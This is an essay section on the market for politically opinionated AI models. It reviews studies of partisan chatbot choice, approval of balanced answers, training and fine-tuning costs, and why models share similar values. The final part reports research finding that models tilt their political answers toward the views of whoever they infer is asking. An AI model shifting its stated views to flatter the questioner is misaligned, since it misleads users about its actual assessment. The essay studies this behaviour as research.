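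Cost is the largest difference between newspapers and AI models. In 1924, towns with one daily paper averaged about 10,700 people, and those with two averaged about 24,000. No town of that size could pay for a leading AI model. A small group can still fine-tune an open-weight model, which is closer to what local papers did when they printed shared news agency reports and added their own editorials. New York papers founded one such agency, the Associated Press, in 1848 to split the cost of getting news by telegraph. Project Tapestry has a similar plan for AI, with a shared base model and separate opinions. But a small-town paper could print the same agency reports as a big-city one, while a model built on a weaker base is worse overall.

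An opinionated model can also lose money on its users and survive if a patron pays for it, as politicians once paid for newspapers. A government or a rich owner might value influence enough to cover the losses for years, as long as people used the model.

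## Do users choose a model for its opinions?

A patron can keep an unprofitable model running but can't make people use it. LeCun expects people to pick the best system regardless of its views, while the argument from cheap training depends on them picking one that agrees with them. Researchers studying thousands of Americans have found that party loyalty has some effect on which general model people choose, and a much larger effect when the models on offer differ only in their politics.

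### An experiment on party and choice

In *Political identity drives choice of large language models* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026), 1,884 people in the United States evaluated answers from four AI systems, including Grok and Claude, and then chose a system when they were being paid for accuracy. The researchers randomized whether each person saw brand names or neutral labels, and whether the political or the general-knowledge answers came first.

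*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later, paid task.

Even with a gap of that size, the two parties' choices overlap a lot. If a market had just two models, one closer to each party, and members of both parties were equally likely to choose the model closer to their own, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60% of each party chose the model closer to it and 40% chose the other. If everyone ignored politics, each party would split evenly, so politics need only have changed the choice of about one person in ten.

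The gap also doesn't reveal how much people care about a model's politics. Törnberg and colleagues describe the two-model market with the formula

gap = tanh(*αd*),

where tanh is a function that turns any positive number into one between 0 and 1. The number *α* measures how strongly users respond to political fit. The less congenial model is further from the user than the other by 2*d*, on a political scale from −1 to 1. A gap of 19.9 points fits *α* = 4.03 if *d* is 0.05, but it fits *α* = 2.02 if *d* is 0.10. In other words, users may care a lot about a small difference between the models, or half as much about a difference twice as large. This uncertainty matters most for models that are more opinionated than today's leading ones. If *d* rose to 0.2, the formula gives a gap of 67 points with the higher *α* and 38 with the lower.

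The gap was wider when people had money at stake, possibly because participants expected the model closer to their own politics to be more accurate. If so, choosing it was a sensible way to try to earn the money, and opinion affected the choice by changing how people judged quality. However, the paid task also came later, after participants had seen the systems' answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of payment from the effect of experience.

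People also tended to stick with a model. Overall, 71% returned to one they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four models. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates imply that about 65% returned when the models had neutral labels and about 77% when they had brand names. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names themselves probably account for the 12-point difference. But most people returned to the same model even without brand names, so they must have liked something about its answers.

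A user's repeated choice of a model needn't be political. Törnberg and colleagues point out that it can also reflect perceived quality or attachment to a brand. Models' answers also differ in length, tone and bluntness, and Republicans and Democrats might differ in how much they like blunt answers. To isolate the effect of opinion, an experiment would need models that were identical except for their politics.

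### Grok without its name

If Republicans choose Grok for its political answers, they should also like those answers when they don't know which model wrote them. Two large studies of anonymous answers found little evidence that they do.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans on how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Participants compared anonymous answers head to head, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Harrison reports that participants from both parties rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. They saw Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral. A Republican judging by the answers alone would have had more reason to choose Google's Gemini than xAI's Grok.

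xAI has since pushed Grok to the right, so a newer study is a better guide. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, recruited 7,434 Americans and covered 20 disputed policies, such as gun control and affirmative action. They took the questions from real posts on Reddit, a discussion website, and included angry posts as well as neutral ones. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues, read one answer about each without knowing which model had written it, and rated how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

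The researchers tested the usual answers of five models. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write one answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side.

| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
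| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, told to take the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, told to take the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, told to balance both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok was the only model whose usual answers pleased liberals and conservatives about equally, because liberals liked its answers less than those of other models. Conservatives approved of Grok's answers no more than they did of GPT's, and slightly less than they did of Claude's. An unlabelled Grok therefore seems to have no general advantage with conservatives.

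This makes it likely that Republicans prefer Grok in large part because Elon Musk owns it and it is known as the anti-"woke" chatbot. But the evidence is indirect, because Stray and colleagues may have used a different version of Grok from the one in the experiment on party and choice, and they grouped people by their view on each issue, not by party. Grok's answers also did better with conservatives than with liberals on some issues, including deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy, so someone who cares most about those issues could have good reason to prefer Grok for its answers.

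Some evidence from outside the laboratory fits either explanation. On X, Musk's social network, users can ask Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, to check a post by mentioning the chatbot's account. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand suggesting that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok. Asking Perplexity takes little more effort than asking Grok, so convenience is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But users can see Grok's name on every reply, so its reputation and Musk's may also affect their choice.

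### When only politics separates two chatbots

He and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of politics. They built two fact-checking chatbots from a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.1. They told one to reflect left-leaning principles and let it search only left-leaning news sites, and gave the other equivalent right-leaning instructions and sites. Participants saw examples of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. The researchers did not tell participants that either bot was liberal or conservative.

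When 293 adults chose one of the bots to check eight headlines, 88.8% of liberals took the left-leaning bot, compared with 35.8% of conservatives. That 53-point gap is more than twice the widest gap in the experiment with Grok and Claude. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because this one leaves out moderates, while the other compares political parties, which both include some. Still, the economics of taste would predict a wider gap here, because the bots were free and shared the same underlying model and interface, so users had little except politics to go on.

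Some participants may have chosen for reasons other than politics. About three-quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning bot, as did more than a third of conservatives. Perhaps they considered The Guardian a more reliable source than Breitbart and were trying to choose on quality. The left-leaning bot was slightly more accurate, correctly labelling between 88% and 91% of true headlines, compared with between 80% and 86% for the right-leaning one.

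People strongly prefer a bot on their own side, but they can still trust one from the other side. He and colleagues had another 412 people use both bots. When a bot correctly called a headline true, people's trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 on a five-point scale. When it correctly called one false, their trust fell by 0.78. Whether the bot shared the person's politics made almost no difference to these effects, except for a small difference on true headlines that were themselves far from the person's politics.

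He and colleagues didn't offer a neutral bot, so their results can't show how many people would have preferred one. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* suggests that many would. Its experiments tested whether Americans would rather get information from an AI or a person. In a paid political fact-checking task with 284 participants, people preferred the AI to a human from the opposing party by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference. They also preferred it to a human from their own party, by 0.23, even though they recognised that all the sources were equally competent.

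The paper attributes this to AI's apparent neutrality. If that is right, a company that gives its chatbot an open political identity loses part of what attracts people to chatbots. A useful next experiment would offer people three equally good chatbots, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one neutral. The share who picked the chatbot on their own side would be a fair estimate of the largest possible market for opinionated models.

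### The price of being even-handed

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on neutral models comes from people's reactions to individual answers. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to be neutral, the answers seemed less slanted and made Republicans modestly more interested in using the models.

Republicans' interest may have risen because they value neutrality. A supporter of opinionated models could instead argue that it rose because most of the original answers seemed left-leaning, so the more neutral versions were closer to Republicans' own views. Democrats provide a better test, since neutral answers usually agree with them less. If Democrats wanted a chatbot on their own side, their interest should have fallen, but the study reports no drop.

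Stray and colleagues measured the effect of neutrality on approval more directly, because they also tested answers that deliberately took the reader's side. Conservatives' average approval was 0.74 for conservative answers and 0.68 for balanced ones, while liberals' was 0.75 for liberal answers and 0.69 for balanced ones. Balanced answers thus scored 0.06 lower with both groups, or about a quarter of one step on the five-point scale. When the researchers asked whether an answer was fair, instead of whether people approved of it, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower.

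Balanced answers might be good business for OpenAI. GPT's balanced answers scored 0.03 lower than its usual ones with liberals but 0.08 higher with conservatives. A company that wants customers from both parties would probably accept that tradeoff.

On some issues, people prefer their own side much more strongly than the averages suggest. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they got a balanced answer on abortion instead of a conservative one. Liberals' approval fell by 14% when they got a balanced answer instead of a liberal one on moving money from the police to social services. Since every balanced answer gave each side one paragraph, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disliking any inclusion of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". People who feel this way about abortion are the most promising customers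 for an opinionated model.

A small loss of approval could also matter more in a market than in a survey. Each participant saw only one answer on an issue, so none had to choose. Someone who rates a balanced answer 0.68 and one that agrees with them 0.74 likes both, but might pick the second every time if both were free and side by side. An advantage of 0.06 could determine which of two equally good chatbots people choose, but it would do little for a chatbot that made more mistakes or cost $20 a month more.

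Hall's essays differ on whether users want AI that agrees with them. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall writes that Democrats, Republicans and independents didn't seem to want sycophantic AI that keeps them in an echo chamber. But *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research suggesting that people like a chatbot better when it is tailored to them and agrees with their politics, although they end up knowing less as a result.

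Both findings could be true if people dislike the idea of an echo chamber but don't notice when they are in one. An answer that agrees with them can seem well reasoned rather than biased. This would help a general model that quietly adapts to each user more than one marketed for its viewpoint, since only customers who choose the second have to admit that they want agreement.

### What people ask for and what they reward

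Few people ask for an opinionated AI when they describe what they want in their own words. For PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries imagined they were instructing an AI and described how it should always behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the answers by the values they expressed. Truthfulness was by far the most common, with 49% requesting it. Another 18% objected to an AI that was biased or tried to influence users. Only 12 people, or about 1%, wanted an AI that would advance a position.

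The survey didn't ask about politics, and the answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention political views might still have a preference when faced with a choice. Sorting the answers also required judgment, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.49).

People also mean different things by "truth" and "bias", which is the more serious difficulty. Some respondents wanted the AI to rely on expert consensus, while others wanted it to reject political correctness or state unpopular facts. Among those who objected to bias, one complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another of a "woke/liberal" one. Two such people could both ask for an unbiased model but choose models with opposite slants.

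Sellers of opinionated models can take advantage of this ambiguity. Truth Social, for example, named its chatbot Truth Search AI. A customer who believes that mainstream chatbots distort the facts can buy an alternative for its accuracy rather than its politics. The potential market for opinionated models is therefore larger than the 1% who openly want an AI with an agenda, though the survey doesn't show how much larger.

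The PRISM participants also talked with AI models, so researchers can compare what people said they valued with the answers they scored highly. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer out of 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these answers from 21 models.

Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of seven qualities. Helpfulness and factual accuracy both scored around 89 out of 100, and "Reflects my values or cultural perspectives" came last, at 54. When participants explained after each conversation why they had preferred the winning answer, the score for values rose to 67 and the other six scores all fell. Values then ranked slightly above creativity and the inclusion of several viewpoints.

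This is some of the best evidence that people underestimate how much they care about shared values, but it isn't conclusive. Participants could mark a reason as not applicable, and they did so for values in 21% of conversations on topics they chose. This excluded many of the cases in which values didn't matter, which would raise the average. People are also often poor judges of why they chose something.

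The scores point to more ordinary preferences. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, even after Chen and colleagues accounted for which model had written it. Lists and headings raised the score by about two points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered it by about two. In later turns, when participants compared two answers from the same model, they didn't favour answers that were closer to their self-descriptions or that used phrases signalling several viewpoints. These measures are crude, since an answer can match a person's politics without using any of their vocabulary.

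Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which answers people would prefer. A better general method, which used the same information for everyone, raised accuracy by 1.11 percentage points. Adding information about the individual raised it by at most 0.13 points. According to Chen and colleagues, another team brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found that fine-tuning a model on one person's ratings worked only marginally better than fine-tuning it on everyone's.

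Knowing the individual should have helped more if people had strong and differing tastes in AI answers, so the result suggests that users largely agree on what makes a good answer, even though about 60% of the PRISM conversations concerned values or controversial subjects. However, participants had a median of only six conversations each, which is very little data for learning someone's tastes. The models of 2023 also offered a limited range of opinions, so a participant who preferred conservative answers, for example, may not have had one among the four on the screen.

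### Why the most popular chatbot can lean left

Everyday use is weaker evidence than an experiment because price, habit and defaults all affect it, but it does show that opinions don't usually decide which model people choose. Americans judged OpenAI's models to be the most left-leaning of any company's, with a perceived slant about four times that of Google's. ChatGPT is still the most popular chatbot in the United States, which it could hardly be without many Republican users. It also leads in South Korea. Arya and Truth Search are not among the leading chatbots, even though they had conservative social networks to promote them.

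People could care about a model's views and still use ChatGPT, because it had a long head start and most of them have never had to choose between it and an equally good model with different politics. As LeCun predicted, they used the best system they knew. When He and colleagues removed the difference in quality between bots, most users picked the one on their own political side. The evidence fits a market in which opinion decides between similar products but rarely makes up for a worse one. If models converge in quality, more users could choose by opinion, which would help opinionated models even if users' tastes stayed the same.

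For now, a model's brand and owner probably attract or repel partisans more than its answers do. Users see the name every time, but they would have to ask several chatbots the same political question to notice a difference in slant. This gives xAI an advantage it didn't have to train into Grok, because Musk's name can draw Republicans even if conservatives like Claude's answers slightly more when they don't know which model wrote them. It also limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can gain from even-handed answers, because a Republican who avoids Claude over what they have heard about Anthropic won't see the balanced replies that might change their mind.

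## Does cheap training produce models that really differ?

An opinionated model can win users only if somebody can afford to build it and its answers differ from what people already get elsewhere. Costs have fallen for anyone altering an existing model or building one that is good but not the best. But the methods that make training cheap, such as starting from another company's model or copying its answers, also make models more alike. Falling costs therefore may not meet the second condition, though the argument from cheap training assumes they will meet both.

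### The cost of building a model or changing one

The most capable models keep getting more expensive to train. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculated that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Growth since then looks a little slower, at about a doubling each year. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

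These are outsiders' estimates, and they may be too high for some companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said people generally overestimate the computing behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that turns operations into dollars:

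cost = operations / (chip speed × share of speed used × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Pre-training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost between about $120 million and $560 million, assuming chips that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reach 15% to 35% of that speed in practice, and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Newer chips would lower the cost, while reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, would raise it.

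The final training run is also only a small part of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that covers much more than training.

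A strong model that trails the leaders costs far less to train. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research over a year, and Denain and Wu estimate that 12.3% of it, or about $27 million, went on final training runs for all the models covered. For MiniMax, the figures were $141 million and 22.6%, or about $32 million, including a video generator. Neither total includes salaries, which made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the leading models that Epoch AI studied in 2024. Many governments could afford that much, but hardly any churches or political magazines could. A narrower project can be much cheaper, such as Votee AI's Cantonese model, which cost around $250,000.

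Fine-tuning is even cheaper. In early 2023, David Rozado fine-tuned one of OpenAI's models on conservative answers to political questions and called the result RightWingGPT. The computing cost less than $300, and the model gave right-leaning answers on political quizzes. Rozado later repeated the exercise with other viewpoints and concluded that it takes "only modest" computing and "a low volume of customized training data" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024).

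Computing has since become a trivial part of the expense. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose a group fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 10,000 sample answers of 1,000 tokens each. That requires

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which would cost between $5 and $24 at Denain and Wu's prices. A real project would need several attempts and a lot of testing. It would also need people to write or check the 10,000 answers, and at even $1 an answer they would cost hundreds of times more than the chips.

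Better methods also make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to do so halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two, even if chips got no cheaper. The pace may have picked up since 2023. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up the search for them.

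The first two premises of the argument from cheap training hold up well, although a national laboratory can still only match last year's best models, at about a third of last year's price. A latecomer can also save money by learning from the leaders' published results and skipping their failed experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in how companies divide their spending. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI did, which would fit a company that needed fewer experiments, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

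### Whether developers can give a model the slant they want

Rozado built RightWingGPT as a demonstration and measured its success with political quizzes. Commercial products have had more mixed results. Brookings gave two quizzes to seven chatbots, five mainstream and two from conservative social networks. One quiz, the Political Compass, uses 62 statements to place people on an economic and a social scale. The other, Pew's typology quiz, uses 16 questions to sort Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question in a new chat, generated three answers and used the most common one. If a chatbot declined to answer, they told it to pick an option, up to five times.

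Gab's Arya was the most conservative chatbot on both scales of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz classified it as a "faith and flag conservative". When asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot either gave both 50 or declined. But Arya answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently, which the scores don't show because they count only the most frequent answer. A chatbot that gives a conservative answer two times out of three gets the same score as one that always does. Some of Arya's inconsistent answers may have varied only between "agree" and "strongly agree".

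Arya also garbled some options, writing "agreeStrongly" or "ly agreeStrong". Heavy fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can damage a model's other skills, which may have happened here. If so, the training Gab used to give Arya its slant also lowered its quality, which an opinionated model most needs to keep.

Brookings attributes Truth Search's left-leaning scores to its reliance on Perplexity, which draws on a wide range of websites. Truth Social seems to have changed which outlets the chatbot cites but not its conclusions. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, the chatbot cited one relevant article alongside others on education, the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party.

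Grok's results depended on the quiz. It had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since earlier tests, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The way xAI has edited Grok may explain the difference. In July 2025, a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". An owner can evidently change a single answer overnight, but hundreds of other answers may stay the same.

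The Washington Post's audit in June 2026 supports the same conclusion, though it measured something different. Schaul recorded whether each short answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. He asked each model every question five times to check that the results were stable. An AI model also scored the answers, and its scores matched his in 98% of cases. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

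Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. On transgender rights, it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matches Musk's public statements. The Decoder interprets this as a sign that someone at the company intervened on particular topics, which would also fit the episode about the threat to civilisation.

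Even if Gab didn't change Arya between the two tests, differences in method could explain why it was the most conservative chatbot in one and leaned left in the other. Brookings used the paid version of Gab's chatbot, while Schaul reached the model through a developer interface and supplied his own system prompt about length and style. If part of Arya's conservatism came from Gab's standing instructions rather than its trained parameters, the Post's test could have removed that part. A quiz also requires only a choice between options, whereas a written answer requires arguments, and a model could learn to choose the conservative option while still drawing its arguments from its pre-training data.

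Developers can still give a model a deliberate slant. Stray and colleagues needed only an instruction to make GPT-5.4 write conservative answers that conservatives liked better than any model's usual ones. The technology was good enough, but the conservative networks' own products fell short. A developer who wants a consistent viewpoint has to train and test for it across all subjects, including in long written answers, which takes more skill and money than a $300 fine-tuning run.

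### Whether independent developers end up with different views

Most developers don't set out to build an opinionated model. The argument from cheap training could still hold if companies in different countries, with different staff and laws, produced models with different outlooks without intending to.

The Economist looked for such differences in July 2026 by putting questions from the World Values Survey to 25 leading models. Researchers have used this survey since 1981 to ask people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs. Some of its questions place respondents on two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular, the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing personal freedom. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length, reports that most of the models gave secular answers that favored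 personal freedom, generally more so than answers from the Western democracies that share those values. Grok's answers favored freedom as much as the other models' did but were much more traditional.

The models differed, but the differences didn't follow nationality. The investor Tunguz points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 have nearly the same position on The Economist's chart. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, are at opposite ends of the secular scale. A customer who chose DeepSeek for its worldview could therefore lose that worldview in the next upgrade.

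Some political questions divided the models more sharply. Grok mostly agreed that very rich people usually deserve their success, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek flatly disagreed. ChatGPT favoured teaching in schools that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Grok opposed it, and Claude set out both sides. DeepSeek's position on Taiwan was far from those of the other models. But all the models agreed about same-sex marriage, and on questions from a survey of American voters, their overall positions were much closer to those of Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to those of Donald Trump's.

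*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of nationality directly. The researchers gave ten American and ten Chinese models two questionnaires, one on moral priorities such as loyalty, fairness and purity, and one on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. Each model answered 20 times in every condition. The researchers compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

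To do this, they treated each set of answers as a list of numbers and first removed any general tendency to give high or low ratings. For a person's answers *x* and a model's answers *y*, the similarity is

(*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …) / (length of *x* × length of *y*),

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. The result is 1 if the two have the same priorities, 0 if their priorities are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Someone who puts loyalty well above purity will match a model that does the same, even if the model gives more extreme ratings.

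All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the questionnaire about justifiable acts, the models' average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. On moral priorities, a model's country of origin had no detectable effect on the gap. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

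The questionnaire on moral priorities does not separate the two countries well, since the average Chinese answers on it resembled individual Americans slightly more than individual Chinese. But the other questionnaire does not have this problem, and the models leaned towards Americans much more than the Chinese average did. In the Washington Post's audit, both DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's argued against the death penalty, even though Chinese respondents rated it as highly justifiable and most Americans support it.

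Qwen 2.5 favoured China in Bladon and Bent's stories about border clashes, and Chinese chatbots repeat the official line on Taiwan, most likely because Chinese developers work hard on the subjects their government cares about and leave the rest alone. The resulting models have the Chinese government's views on sovereignty but roughly the same views as American models on divorce. That may satisfy a government, but it is much less than the distinct civilisational outlook that supporters of national models hope for.

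*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture of small differences and broad agreement. More than 96% of the models tested fell in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. The differences between models were stable. When the researchers gave seven models the tests with ten different introductions, the choice of model explained between 90% and 98% of the variation in scores, and the wording explained less than 2%. These leanings may not matter much for other tasks, since a model's position didn't significantly predict its mistakes when it judged the political bias of 1,063 news articles.

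Changing the language has a larger effect than changing the introduction. In October 2026, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave the Political Compass to American, Chinese and French models in three languages (*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*). The table shows the models' economic scores, from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
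|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |

Every score is left of centre, and in English the five models are within 1.4 points of one another. Mistral Large is the furthest right in English but the furthest left in Spanish, so a buyer who wants the most right-leaning model for Spanish-speaking customers might get the most left-leaning one by relying on an English test. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five change order between English and another language, depending on the language and the scale, though some of those pairs were almost tied to begin with.

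Translation doesn't explain most of these shifts. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with machine translations, 12 of the 13 most reliable shifts remained. The choice of test matters more. Another study they cite put 239 statements from European voting guides to six models in five languages and found very few significant differences.

Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, compared GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They likewise found that answers to 260 World Values Survey questions clustered more by language than by model. This is compatible with Haslett and colleagues' result, because changing the language can change a model's answers without bringing them closer to the views of that language's speakers.

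The Economist describes research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who asked several models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured the regime, compared with the answers in English. This kind of variety doesn't require many developers, since one American model can present different national views to different users. Nobody planned it, and users can't easily see it.

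### Why separate models resemble one another

The similarity goes beyond politics. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Almost all the answers fell into two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Models also share mistakes, which is stronger evidence of similarity than shared right answers, since two models can agree on a right answer simply because it is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This weakens the case for having many models as insurance, which depends on their flaws being independent.

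Shared training text is one reason models end up similar. In pre-training, every developer tries to lower the same number, called loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a model can compress text, which depends on how well it predicts what comes next. Two models that predict the same text almost perfectly must make almost the same predictions, whoever built them. Much of the text is the same because many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Tunguz notes that 46% of it is in English.

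Models trained on different text can differ greatly in their views. The Economist also tested Talkie, a model whose developers used only text from before 1931. It rated God as extremely important, described itself as "very proud" to be a British citizen, and expressed a stronger belief in law and order than any of the frontier models. But this outlook comes from excluding nearly a century of writing, along with the knowledge in it. Training a modern model only on one country's texts would involve a milder version of the same tradeoff, and most countries don't have enough text to try.

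Models also become alike through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model learns from them how to reason or write code, but it also picks up the stronger model's tone, habits and handling of contested subjects, unless the developer filters those out. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese company. Testers have also found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. That is weak evidence of distillation, because the web now contains a lot of Claude's writing and the model could have picked up the name there, though either route would reduce the variety among models by about as much.

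Some developers reuse parts of other companies' models, and South Korea has had to decide how much reuse to allow. Its programme for sovereign foundation models required the competing teams to build their own models from scratch. Around the start of 2026, critics pointed out that Naver's entry used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen to turn images into numbers for the language model. Another critic accused the start-up Upstage of building on a model from Z.ai, and Upstage opened its training records to rebut this. The government dropped Naver in January 2026.

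The dispute was about technical independence, and the rule is a poor guide to whether a model has its own views. A component that processes images probably has little influence on what a chatbot says about Japanese colonial rule. But a Korean team could start with random parameters, train on the global web and then fine-tune the model on answers copied from an American one. That model would count as trained from scratch, yet its opinions could be more foreign than those of Naver's model.

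Cheap training therefore tends to make models more alike. The inexpensive ways to get a good model are to train on the same web text others use, copy a better model's answers, or start from published weights, and with each one the new model picks up someone else's views. A developer can remove those views afterwards, but has to know which ones to look for.

### How a model adapts to the person asking

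Nearly all of these tests wrongly treat the score as a fixed property of the model, when it also depends on who the model infers is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass, Pew's typology questions and 1,540 Pew opinion-poll questions with known answers from Democrats and Republicans.

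All six models leaned left on all three tests when they had no information about the questioner. The researchers then measured whether each model's spread of answers was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans' on the 500 poll questions that divided the parties most. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the answers would have to move along the scale to match a party's. The models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. The researchers then asked the questions again after one opening sentence: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share closer to Democrats dropped to between 14% and 43%. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

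The models shifted eight times as far to the right as to the left, partly because models that already answer like Democrats have less room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models also already assume a left-leaning questioner. When the researchers asked the models who was likely to be asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most divisive questions, the models judged 75% of the time that the questioner wanted the Democrats' answer. Models' reports about their own reasoning are often unreliable, so this evidence is suggestive at most. The researchers accept that the lean is real but deny that one score can describe it.

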